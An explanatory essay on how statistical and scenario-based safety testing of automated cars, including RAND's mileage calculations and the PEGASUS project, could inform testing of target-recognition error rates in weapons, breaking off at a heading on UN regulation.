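# What the safety testing of automated cars can teach the testing of target recognition in weapons

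## What must be proved about an automated car and about a weapon

Target recognition is the function of a weapon that assigns a detected object to a class, such as tank, truck or ambulance. Armed forces have funded research on it for decades. Recent systems use neural networks, as automated cars do to tell a cyclist from a lamp post. The car has to avoid the people it recognises, while the weapon has to strike some of the things it recognises and spare the rest. But testers of both must show that the machine rarely errs before it operates near people whom an error could kill.

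Serious errors are hard to find by testing because some are so rare that a tester can run thousands of trials without seeing one, and others are so varied that each occurs once, in circumstances nobody thought to list. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that many high-consequence failures occur at very low frequencies. It also estimates that the combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy action that a system may meet could easily run to billions or trillions.

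A 2023 crash in San Francisco illustrates this variety. A human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing a street at night and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car braked hard and struck her, failed to detect her once she lay underneath it, and then moved to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, the engineer and former Navy fighter pilot Mary Cummings (2026) attributes the dragging to design limits: such cars have no sensors for objects beneath them, and the vision software kept no memory of the woman. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 uses the term "functional insufficiency" for this kind of limit, which can cause harm even though no part has failed.

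### From a scene to an action

The chain from scene to action begins with a sensor. Cars carry cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Weapons and surveillance aircraft use cameras, infrared sensors and synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes and works by day or night. Software searches the image for regions that stand out from the background. A classifier then gives each region a score for every class it is built to recognise, such as 0.82 for tank and 0.11 for truck. In current systems the classifier is usually a neural network, whose makers adjusted its internal numbers on many labelled images until its scores matched the labels. A threshold turns the scores into a single label.

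In a car, planning software combines the labels with positions and speeds and chooses to brake, steer or carry on. In a weapon, the label enters what the military calls a "detect-to-engage" sequence. The think tank CNAS (2021) lists functions that software may take over in that sequence, including tracking targets, cueing them to a human operator, ranking them, timing the shot and guiding the munition over the last stretch. Whether a person has to approve the attack matters a great deal for responsibility, but either way, a test of target recognition has to measure how often the label is wrong.

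Some fatal targeting mistakes happen before a weapon's sensors detect anything. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings distinguishes two layers of target identification. People decide that a target is legitimate, and the weapon then has to find that target and no other. When NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three journalists, the weapon flew to the coordinates it was given, but they were wrong. A Tomahawk missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 may be a similar case. Katie Livingstone reports in Air Force Times (2026) that former military officials blamed stale data supplied by people, although the Pentagon had not yet given an official explanation. Tests of target recognition cannot detect errors in a target list, and even perfect recognition would not correct them.

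### The two errors

A false target is a civilian, friendly or otherwise protected person or object that the system labels as a target. A missed target is a real target that the system fails to label as one. People also make both errors. In 1994, two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board.

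A weapon's false target corresponds to phantom braking, in which a car makes an emergency stop for an obstacle that does not exist, and a missed target corresponds to a pedestrian whom the car does not detect. Cummings sorted San Francisco crashes of self-driving cars, using 2023 data, and classed 50% as possible false detections and 10% as missed detections, such as Waymo cars running into poles, gates and flooded roads. The false detections are uncertain because Cummings infers them from cars that braked and were hit from behind, which can also happen when a car brakes for a real hazard. She suspects false detections because only about 30% of human drivers' crashes are of this type. Shares of crashes are also not error rates, since they leave out all the occasions on which the car detected objects correctly. The more useful finding for a tester is that developers had anticipated missed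 detections and planning mistakes, which together made up 17% of the crashes, but the two larger categories (false detections, and mistakes after unexpected actions by others) emerged only after the cars went into service.

Changing the threshold to reduce one error tends to increase the other. If engineers raise the score that a region needs for the label "tank" from 0.6 to 0.9, the system no longer mislabels an ambulance that scores 0.7, but it also misses a half-hidden tank with the same score. Testers show this trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of real targets found against the share of other objects wrongly labelled as targets, over a range of thresholds. A false-target rate is of little use to a buyer without the missed-target rate at the same threshold, because a weapon that never labels anything has no false targets but misses every real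 one.

Cars and weapons also differ in which error is more tolerable. A car maker can lean towards caution by having the car brake when in doubt, which causes some phantom braking. For a weapon, caution means not labelling an object as a target when in doubt, which leads to missed targets. The number missed can be large. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. (This is a practitioner's estimate, and her article gives no test data for it.) A missed tank may go on to kill soldiers on the weapon's own side, but a false target is the error that leads the weapon itself to attack people it must not attack.

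It is also the error that matters most in law. Article 48 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Practice Relating to Rule 1*, obliges the parties to a conflict to "at all times distinguish between the civilian population and combatants". This principle of distinction also protects civilian objects. According to the aid organisation Diakonia, it binds all states as customary law and rules out any weapon that does not allow the distinction. A weapon that chooses what to strike by target recognition relies on that recognition to comply, so its false-target rate is part of the evidence that a commander can lawfully use it.

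The rule itself sets no numerical threshold, and a test cannot supply one. In 2019 Cummings proposed that such a weapon should have to identify targets better than people do in similar circumstances. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* that more accurate recognition could benefit civilians by reducing misidentification, the leading cause of inadvertent engagements. Applying these positions requires a measured error rate, but in 2019 Cummings thought engineers did not know how to test for either kind of error, in weapons or in driverless cars.

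### Counting errors

Rates for cars are usually given per mile driven. The equivalent unit for a weapon is the encounter, one occasion on which its sensor meets an object it must classify. The false-target rate is the share of encounters with protected people and objects in which the weapon labels them as targets. The missed-target rate is the share of encounters with real targets in which the weapon fails to label them as targets.

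The operational design domain is the stated conditions (place, weather, traffic or clutter, time) in which the makers intend the system to work. Clutter is everything the sensor picks up that is not a target. The operational profile adds how often each condition occurs in use. Two units might use the same weapon in the same domain, "open country and villages, no snow", but one might have nine-tenths of its encounters in villages and the other far fewer. Their profiles would then differ, and if the weapon errs more often among houses, their error rates would differ too.

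Suppose now that a tester records 200 encounters with civilian trucks and the system labels two of them as targets. The observed rate is 1%. Another 200 encounters would probably give a slightly different count, so the true rate may be higher. The confidence bound is the highest error rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence, here 95%. In this example it is 3.1%: if the system really erred in 3.1% of such encounters, a tester would see two errors or fewer only about one time in twenty. With 20 errors in 2,000 encounters the observed rate is again 1%, but the bound falls to just under 1.5%. (How many trials a really demanding bound requires is the question that RAND, an American research institute, worked out for cars in 2016.)

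The calculation assumes that the encounters are a fair sample of the operational profile and that one result does not depend on another. Two hundred pictures of one truck in one field are closer to one encounter than to 200. For the same reason, it matters whether the evidence comes from live trials, which use the real sensor and real objects outdoors, or from simulation and stored images. A tester can easily run millions of simulated encounters, but they contain only the circumstances that somebody put into the simulation. Cummings therefore argues for physical test ranges, since the unexpected failures of automated cars came to light on real streets.

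### What "99% accurate" leaves out

A maker might claim that its target recognition is 99% accurate. Researchers do score near 99% on MSTAR, a set of radar images of vehicles from the 1990s, and more than half of the studies of target recognition with synthetic aperture radar still rely on it (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *ATRNet-STAR*). The number can support a decision only if one knows which objects it covers, under what conditions, and per what unit.

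MSTAR contains ten types of military vehicle, and a classifier's score is the share of images it labels with the right type. Even a 99% score is close to irrelevant to the legal question. The score falls when the classifier confuses one enemy vehicle with another, although that mistake produces neither a false target nor a missed one. It doesn't measure how often the classifier would call a family car a tank, because the set contains no family cars.

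Even a test that includes civilian vehicles can mislead if the mixture is wrong. Suppose a system correctly identifies 99% of tanks and 99% of civilian vehicles. In 10,000 encounters in a city, 100 with tanks and 9,900 with civilian vehicles, it would find 99 of the tanks but also label 99 civilian vehicles as tanks. Its recall, the share of real targets it finds, would be 99%, but its precision, the share of its target labels that are correct, would be 50%. On a plain with 5,000 tanks and 5,000 civilian vehicles, the same system would have a precision of 99%. Accuracy would also mislead in the city, where a worthless system that never labelled anything as a tank would be right in 9,900 of the 10,000 encounters, or 99% of the time. The city is the more worrying case because fighting is increasingly moving into cities, where civilians and combatants intermingle and civilian objects stand close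 to military ones, according to the ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflict in 2019* (2019).

Conditions matter just as much. The MSTAR vehicles stand on grass, in the centre of the image, and most of the public pictures show them from two similar angles. To escape these limits, Liu and colleagues built a larger set of 194,324 radar images, showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, at a factory, in woodland and on two kinds of open ground. They separated standard conditions, in which training and test images resemble each other, from extended conditions, in which one factor changes. In one extended test, the classifier is trained on vehicles on open ground and tested on vehicles among buildings and trees, which hide part of the vehicle or add their own echoes. In another, it is trained on images from a radar looking down at 15 degrees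 and tested on the same vehicles at 30, 45 and 60. Methods that had done well on earlier sets could not handle such changes of scene and angle.

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reported a similar experience at the US Air Force with an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Major General Daniel Simpson said that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its confidence score was 90%. That score is the program's own output, not a confidence bound, which is calculated by counting errors against known answers. Simpson didn't give the number of trials, so nobody can calculate a bound for the 25%.

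An average over many conditions hides the same problem. Livingstone cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which the Maven targeting system correctly identified roughly 60% of objects overall but less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts correctly identified 84% overall. If the operational profile had included more fog, Maven's overall figure would have been lower with the same software.

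Finally, the meaning of an error rate depends on whether it is counted per picture or per encounter. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 in an hour, and an error in 1% of them means 360 wrong labels, though software that follows an object from one picture to the next can correct many of these. An error rate of 1% per encounter is a much stronger claim. Even at that rate, a weapon that passes 100 civilian vehicles on its flight has a 63% chance of mistaking at least one for a target, if the errors are independent.

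Car makers have spent years developing ways to produce better evidence than a single percentage, but three differences may limit what a weapon tester can borrow from them. First, *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, expects a weapon's adversary to try to cause errors with false data, electronic warfare or inputs designed to fool the classifier. Second, armed forces keep their performance problems to themselves, as Cummings points out, whereas US regulators require companies to report the crashes of automated cars on public roads. Third, realistic trials of weapons are scarce, because few testers can film a Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missile from many angles and in all weathers, as anyone can with pedestrians.

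## RAND's 2016 calculation: how many miles, and how many trials

Between 2009 and 2015, Google's automated cars drove about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. This record could not show whether the cars were safer than human drivers, because traffic in the United States kills only about one person per 92 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, Kalra and Paddock used textbook statistics to calculate that enough evidence would take at least hundreds of millions of miles, and for some purposes billions.

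RAND's formulas work equally well for a weapon if encounters replace miles. The number needed then falls to hundreds or thousands of encounters, though a weapon tester may struggle to run even that many.

### A test without a single failure

The simplest case is a fleet that finishes its test without killing anyone. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, so the chance of completing one mile without a death is 1 − F. If what happens in one mile does not affect the next, the chance of completing n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ.

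Even a dangerous fleet can be lucky for a while. The tester therefore chooses n so large that a fleet exactly at the benchmark would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a death:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving for n at 95% confidence gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F). For any confidence C, the formula is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and when F is very small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so n at 95% confidence is roughly 3/F.

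Traffic crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. For 95% confidence, dividing 2.996 by 0.0000000109 gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A tester who wanted 50% confidence, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, would need 64 million miles, and one who wanted 99% would need 422 million.

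Deaths are also rarer than injuries or crashes. American drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and the same formula gives 3.9 million failure-free miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard objected in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016) that testing was practical if crashes were counted instead, since seat belts and air bags will keep many crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving. He read a figure of about a million miles off RAND's graph. A fleet of 100 cars could drive that distance in a year at 10,000 miles each. His proposal assumes that an automated car's crashes are no deadlier than a human driver's, which a count of crashes cannot show.

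A weapon tester can similarly count every object wrongly labeled as a target, including those where an operator would have stopped the attack. These errors are more frequent than wrongful deaths, so a test of feasible size can provide more evidence about them.

### Why the harder questions need billions

Real fleets do have accidents, and a buyer may want to know the actual fatality rate instead of an upper limit. Suppose the buyer wants to estimate it to within 20%, at 95% confidence. A count of x rare events varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √x, so 1.96 × √x must not exceed 0.2 × x. This means x must be at least (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet of 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

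Proving that the cars are better than people is about as hard. A fleet that really is 20% safer would have 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. A test at 95% confidence requires a gap of about 11, because chance alone can move a count of 43 by that much. The fleet would therefore fail about half the time, whenever chance pushed its count above 43, even though it is safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that raising its chance of passing, which statisticians call the power of the test, to 80% would take more than 11 billion miles. If the fleet were only 5% safer, the test would take 215 billion miles and nearly 10,000 years.

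| Aim of the test, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, with no failures, that the rate is no higher than the benchmark | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

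The journal version, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to safety* (2016), has the same figures. It also warns that the test miles must have the same mix of conditions as real driving, and that developers will keep changing the cars during the test. Even the estimate of 11 billion miles is optimistic, because the calculation treats the rate for human drivers as known and fixed. But the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and crashes go unreported.

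Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety". They recommended other methods alongside road tests, such as simulation and scenario testing, and expected some uncertainty to remain even then.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Software engineers had reached this conclusion more than twenty years earlier. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what a tester can infer from software that has run for some time without failing. If the tester starts with no opinion about its reliability, the chance that it will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight, and to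 get even odds that a program will last a billion hours, a tester would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure.

In the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a tester running one copy would wait over a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

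But Butler and Finelli also described such testing as feasible for systems that rarely receive inputs. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its chance of error per input has to be tiny. A system that receives one input a day can have a much higher chance of error per input and still be as reliable per hour. If each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 1.3 years for one that receives one a day, and 16 days for one that receives one a month.

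A weapon has relatively few encounters, so it is closer to the slow systems if the tester counts encounters rather than camera images. But Butler and Finelli warned that tests of slow systems usually take much longer than a tenth of a second, and that someone has to check whether each answer was right. A live trial of a weapon needs a range, target vehicles and often an aircraft.

Weapons may also face a less demanding standard. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology that protects a crew from the enemy also makes system faults more likely. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they revisited their earlier article and rejected the common reading that it had set one numerical limit for all software. How much a tester can prove depends on the system and the evidence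 available about it.

### How many trials a weapon needs

Suppose a buyer wants 95% confidence that a weapon's false-target rate is no more than 1%. By RAND's formula, the weapon must get through ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) encounters with protected people and objects without error, which rounds up to 299. For a rate of 0.1%, the number is 2,995. If the weapon makes one error, the tester needs a total of 473 encounters to support the 1% bound, and if it makes two, 628.

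The harder questions also become manageable. Estimating a false-target rate of about 1% to within 20% would take about 9,600 encounters. If soldiers mislabelled 1% of civilian vehicles in the same conditions, showing that a weapon was 20% better would take about 12,400 encounters, and showing that it made half as many errors about 1,240. (These figures assume that somebody has already measured the soldiers' error rate, and measuring it would require a large trial of its own.)

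The numbers are smaller than RAND's because the error rates are much higher. A false-target rate of 1% is not a strict standard, because it gives a 63% chance of at least one mistake on a flight past 100 civilian vehicles. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a rate of about 0.01% per encounter. Showing that a system meets that rate takes about 29,800 encounters without an error, which is far fewer than billions but more than most test ranges could stage with real vehicles.

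The number of encounters needed grows with the number of conditions in which the weapon must be tested. Suppose there are ten, such as woodland in summer, a village at night and open ground in snow. If the tester spreads 299 error-free encounters evenly over all ten, the 1% bound holds for that mixture as a whole. But each condition has had only about 30 encounters, which support a bound of only 9.5%. A weapon that mislabelled one civilian vehicle in ten in snow, but none on bare ground, would have about a 4% chance of passing all 30 encounters in snow. To support a 1% bound in every condition, the tester needs 10 × 299, or 2,990, error-free encounters.

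A good weapon could easily fail such a test. If its true false-target rate were 0.1% in all ten conditions, ten times better than the requirement, it would have a 74% chance of completing the 299 encounters in any one condition without error, but only a 5% chance of completing all 2,990. The test has low power, so a developer who agrees to it needs a weapon far better than the stated requirement to have a good chance of passing. Allowing one error per condition, with 473 encounters in each, would raise this weapon's chance of passing to about 42%, but would require 4,730 encounters.

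Live trials are scarce. If a programme can fire 50 live shots, each giving one independent encounter with a protected object, a perfect score supports an upper bound of 5.8% on the error rate. Testers would spend many of those shots on real targets, which give no information about false targets. They can gather more encounters by flying the sensor past vehicles on an aircraft without releasing the weapon. At ten encounters a day, 2,990 would take 299 days on the range, and testers would still have to arrange for snowy conditions.

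Testing with stored images and simulation is cheaper by orders of magnitude. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but pointed to new doubts about the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each answer was correct.

### When 1,000 images are worth 170 trials

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a drone films 20 civilian vehicles, 50 images of each, and the classifier labels none of the 1,000 images as a target. If the images were independent, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the false-alarm rate. But the 50 images of one truck show the same shape and paint, and probably the same light and background. A classifier that mistakes the truck for a launcher in one image is therefore more likely to do so in the others.

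Statisticians correct for this with a factor called the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of images per vehicle and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results for the same vehicle. The factor measures how much more an average of correlated results varies than an average of independent ones. With 50 images per vehicle and a mild correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 1,000 images are therefore equivalent to about 1,000 / 5.9, or 170, independent trials, which support a bound of about 1.75%, nearly six times the naive figure.

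Taking more images of the same 20 vehicles hardly helps. However many the drone takes, they are equivalent to at most 20 / 0.1 = 200 independent trials, too few for the 1% bound. With 50 images of each vehicle, the tester would need 36 vehicles to reach that bound.

The correlation is hard to know because a test without errors cannot show whether errors cluster. The tester has to take a value from earlier tests or guess. At a correlation of 0.5, the same 1,000 images would count as only 39 trials, and the bound would rise to about 7%.

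Car testers have the same difficulty. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to intervene or let a car continue, and they concede that treating its successive decisions as independent is an approximation at best. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives assessors a way to quantify doubts about independence and see whether they change the conclusion. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), consecutive failures require more further testing than the same number scattered through the test.

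### The wrong mixture of conditions

Kalra and Paddock warn that test conditions must match those of actual use. If people drive 10% of their miles in snow, the test fleet must too. The mix of conditions in which a weapon will be used is harder to know beforehand, and getting it wrong can invalidate the calculation.

Suppose a weapon's false-target rate is 0.2% in open country and 2% in villages. A unit that has 90% of its encounters in villages and the rest in open country will see an average rate of 1.82%. In a test of 299 encounters with the same mix, the weapon would have about a 0.4% chance of making no errors and so passing. If the test range is mostly open ground and only 10% of the encounters take place in villages, the average rate falls to 0.38% and the chance of passing rises to 32%. If it passes, the tester would certify a rate of no more than 1% for a weapon whose rate in service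 is 1.82%.

A tester who knows the rate in each condition can recalculate the average for a new profile, which is another reason to test conditions separately. This works only for the conditions on the list. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" that an environment puts on software well enough to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

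### Why a software change weakens earlier evidence

Suppose a classifier makes its first error in the 200th of 299 encounters. The developer retrains it with images of the vehicle it got wrong, and the new version completes the remaining 99 encounters without error. Those 99 encounters support a bound of 3% on the new version's error rate. Reporting 299 encounters with no uncorrected errors would be misleading, because the first 200 tested the old version.

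A tester cannot assume that the earlier 200 count for the new version, even if the developer only meant to remove a fault. Littlewood and Strigini explained that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm the new fault might do. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time afterwards. The worry is greater with a neural network, because retraining adjusts the same internal numbers that produced the correct answers on other vehicles.

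Replaying stored images from the first 200 encounters is a sensible way to check the new version for new faults. But those images are weaker evidence than fresh ones, particularly if the developer has trained on them or used them to choose between versions.

Fixing errors improves software quickly at first, but later repairs help less. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to below 0.1% after the sixth. In a command and control system for which Littlewood and Strigini give figures, nearly twelve times as much running time brought less than a fourfold increase in the average time between failures.

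A developer might try to project this improvement forward. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted growth models, which make such projections, to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the times a human driver took over from the car. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues recommended such forecasts for planning but argued against basing safety decisions on them.

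Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls the RAND paper dated and lists points that later work has added. The first is that every software update, perhaps weekly, may invalidate earlier experience, as may every change in the environment. Armed forces that update a classifier to recognise a new enemy vehicle would face the same problem, with far fewer encounters from which to gather new evidence.

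Statisticians have looked for ways to keep some earlier evidence after a change, since discarding all of it every time would be too severe. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers an automated car that stays in one city while the seasons change. If weather and traffic data indicate that the new season has fewer dangerous combinations of conditions, an assessor can carry over some of the earlier evidence and ask for less new testing. A weapon usually moves from an orderly test range to the harder conditions of a battlefield, which makes carrying over evidence more difficult to justify.

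### Credit for what the tester already knows

RAND's calculation leaves out everything learned before the test. A developer who has inspected the design, run simulations and seen similar systems succeed has some reason for confidence, and Bayesian statistics can take that evidence into account. The tester starts with a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible error rate before the test, and updates it with the results. This gives a direct probability for the error rate, such as a 95% chance that it is below 1%. RAND's 95% instead means that a fleet whose true failure rate equalled the benchmark would fail the test 19 times out of 20.

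When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a full probability distribution over error rates. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues applied to cars, requires much less. The assessor states one belief, such as 90% confidence that the system has met its engineering target, and the lowest credible error rate. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

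For a test without failures, the result is short enough to write out. Let θ be the prior confidence that the error rate is at or below the target ε, and let p be the bound that the tester wants to prove. The least favourable prior puts all the good cases exactly at ε and all the bad cases just above p, where they are hardest to detect. After n trials without failure, the probability that the rate is no more than p is at least

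θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose a car maker is already 90% confident that its cars cause no more than one death per 10 billion miles, about a hundredth of the human rate. To be 95% sure that they are at least as safe as human drivers, it needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. Similarly, a tester who is 90% confident that a weapon's false-target rate is no more than 0.1% needs 83 encounters without error to be 95% sure that the rate is no more than 1%, where RAND's formula requires 299. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that high prior confidence could reduce the test miles for a car to a feasible number.

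These savings depend almost entirely on θ, the prior confidence. The weapon tester needs 173 encounters if θ is 80%, and 326 if it is 50%, which is more than with no prior. At 95% the formula requires no trials, because the assessor already believes the conclusion. With this method, much of the proof must therefore come from the evidence for the prior rather than from trials.

A single error in the test can also eliminate the reduction in encounters that prior confidence allows. If the prior confidence in a rate of 0.1% or better is still 90%, and the best credible rate is one error in 100,000 encounters, Zhao and colleagues' formula requires about 760 encounters for the 1% bound after one error. The ordinary calculation requires 473. The 90% might have rested on a belief that the system was nearly perfect, and an error is strong evidence against that belief because a nearly perfect system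 would hardly ever err.

The type of error also matters. Salako and Muhammad extend the method to classifiers and give an example in which 50,000 decisions contain two false alarms and two missed dangers. They find that if a log records only the total number of failures, even a cautious reading of it can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. A weapon's test log would need to record false targets and missed targets separately.

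For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence could come from a separate safety system that monitors the learned software and brings the car to a safe stop. This system would be simple enough to verify by conventional means. Weapons can have simple safeguards too, such as a rule that they will not attack outside a fixed area. But no comparably simple device can check whether a vehicle inside that area is a tank or a tractor, so the false-target rate there still depends on the classifier.

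The other source is a track record. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and one had no prior opinion of it, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). To reach 90%, a weapon developer would need eight earlier classifiers, all similar to the new one and all known from long service to have met the 0.1% target. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

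## The PEGASUS project and testing by scenario

Most of the hundreds of millions of miles in RAND's calculation would not test a car's abilities. Scenario-based testing replaces these miles with chosen situations, such as a car cutting in on a motorway, whose details the tester varies. The German project PEGASUS developed this approach for automated motorway driving between January 2016 and June 2019, with funding from the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy. DLR's *PEGASUS*, a project page of the German Aerospace Center, lists Opel and Audi among the participants.

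*PEGASUS*, the final report by Speh, Brade and colleagues on the parts maker Bosch's share of the work, gives the project's two main questions as how good an automated vehicle has to be and how its makers can prove that it is that good. The tests were meant to show that a system copes with situations in which human drivers tend to crash, and also to find situations that are hard only for a machine. A weapon tester likewise has to check that the software copes with objects that might fool a soldier, such as a tractor under a camouflage net, and to find objects that might fool only the software, such as an ambulance whose radar echo resembles a launcher's.

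Makers of driver assistance systems traditionally proved them safe by driving many test kilometres on tracks and public roads. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) considered this too expensive for automated cars and proposed a way of describing scenarios that engineers could use from the first discussion of hazards to the final test.

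### From a sentence to a single test

In that process, experts who discuss hazards need scenarios described in ordinary language, while a simulator needs exact numbers. Menzel and colleagues therefore describe each scenario at three levels.

A functional scenario is a description in words, drawn from an agreed vocabulary: "On a straight three-lane motorway, a slower car moves from the neighbouring lane into the lane of the automated car, close in front of it." A logical scenario turns the words into parameters and gives each a range. A concrete scenario picks one value from every range. With illustrative numbers, the cut-in might look like this:

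| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 80 to 130 km/h | 110 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 60 to 130 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Gap when the other car crosses the lane marking | 5 to 60 m | 20 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2 to 7 s | 3 s |
| Lane width | 3.5 to 3.75 m | 3.75 m |

The logical scenario can also include conditions, such as the condition in this example that the other car is slower. It can also include a probability distribution for each parameter, which shows how often each value occurs in real traffic.

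To turn the concrete scenario into a test, the tester adds the expected behaviour and decides where to run it. In this example the automated car closes the gap at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, and would hit the other car after 2.4 seconds if neither changed speed. If it starts braking half a second after the other car crosses the marking, a gentle deceleration of about 2.2 m/s² prevents the crash. If the gap is less than about 8.5 metres, even an emergency stop at 8 m/s² cannot prevent it. The tester therefore learns more from gaps of 8, 9 and 10 metres than from gaps of 50 and 55, which a working system should handle in the same way.

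Choosing these values sensibly matters because the combinations multiply. Ten values for each of the five parameters give 100,000 concrete scenarios. If a simulated run takes one second, a computer finishes them in 28 hours. At five minutes per run, a test track would need 347 days of continuous testing. The choice of ten values is also arbitrary. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) points out that one logical scenario can produce infinitely many concrete ones, depending on how finely the tester divides the ranges.

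PEGASUS also sorted the contents of a scene into layers. The six-layer version covers the shape of the road, its furniture and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. The layers help a tester notice omissions. For example, the table above has values for the road and the moving objects, but none for rain, low sun or the faded markings at a building site.

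### The database, the simulator and the road

PEGASUS wanted to collect scenarios from traffic, in addition to those that engineers invent. In the process presented at a conference (PEGASUS, 2019), software converts recorded drives into a common format, calculates measures from them, and assigns each event to a logical scenario in a database. Testers then vary the parameters and run the resulting scenarios in simulation, on a proving ground and on the road. The outcomes contribute to a statement about the system's safety.

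*Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) explains that a recorded event belongs to an existing logical scenario if all its values lie within that scenario's ranges. If they don't, engineers can create a new scenario. The recordings also show how often each value occurs. For example, if only 3 of 10,000 recorded cut-ins have a gap of less than 10 metres, the tester knows roughly how rare such a cut-in is.

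Simulation supplies most of the test volume, but it is useful only if it resembles reality. For the project, Bosch built models of radar and camera sensors that reproduce effects such as a limited field of view, objects hiding one another, and noise. On a project poster, Groh, Wagner and colleagues assumed that nobody can validate a simulator as a whole. Their solution was to run the same scenarios on real roads and in simulation and compare the results. Where the two agree, simulated variations of that scenario may count towards the test volume. If they agree on a cut-in at 20 metres in dry weather, that is a reason to trust the simulator at 18 metres, but little reason to trust it in heavy rain, which affects cameras and radar differently.

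Engineers still use the three levels. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that specified logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system, and others who use such scenarios to evaluate performance or group recorded traffic. It also tries to clarify the word "concrete", which can mean that the tester has fixed whole trajectories or only certain attributes. For a weapon, the tester might fix the sensor's entire flight path or only the range at which a vehicle first comes into view. Two testers could therefore report the same "scenario" after showing the classifier quite different images.

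### The UN regulation

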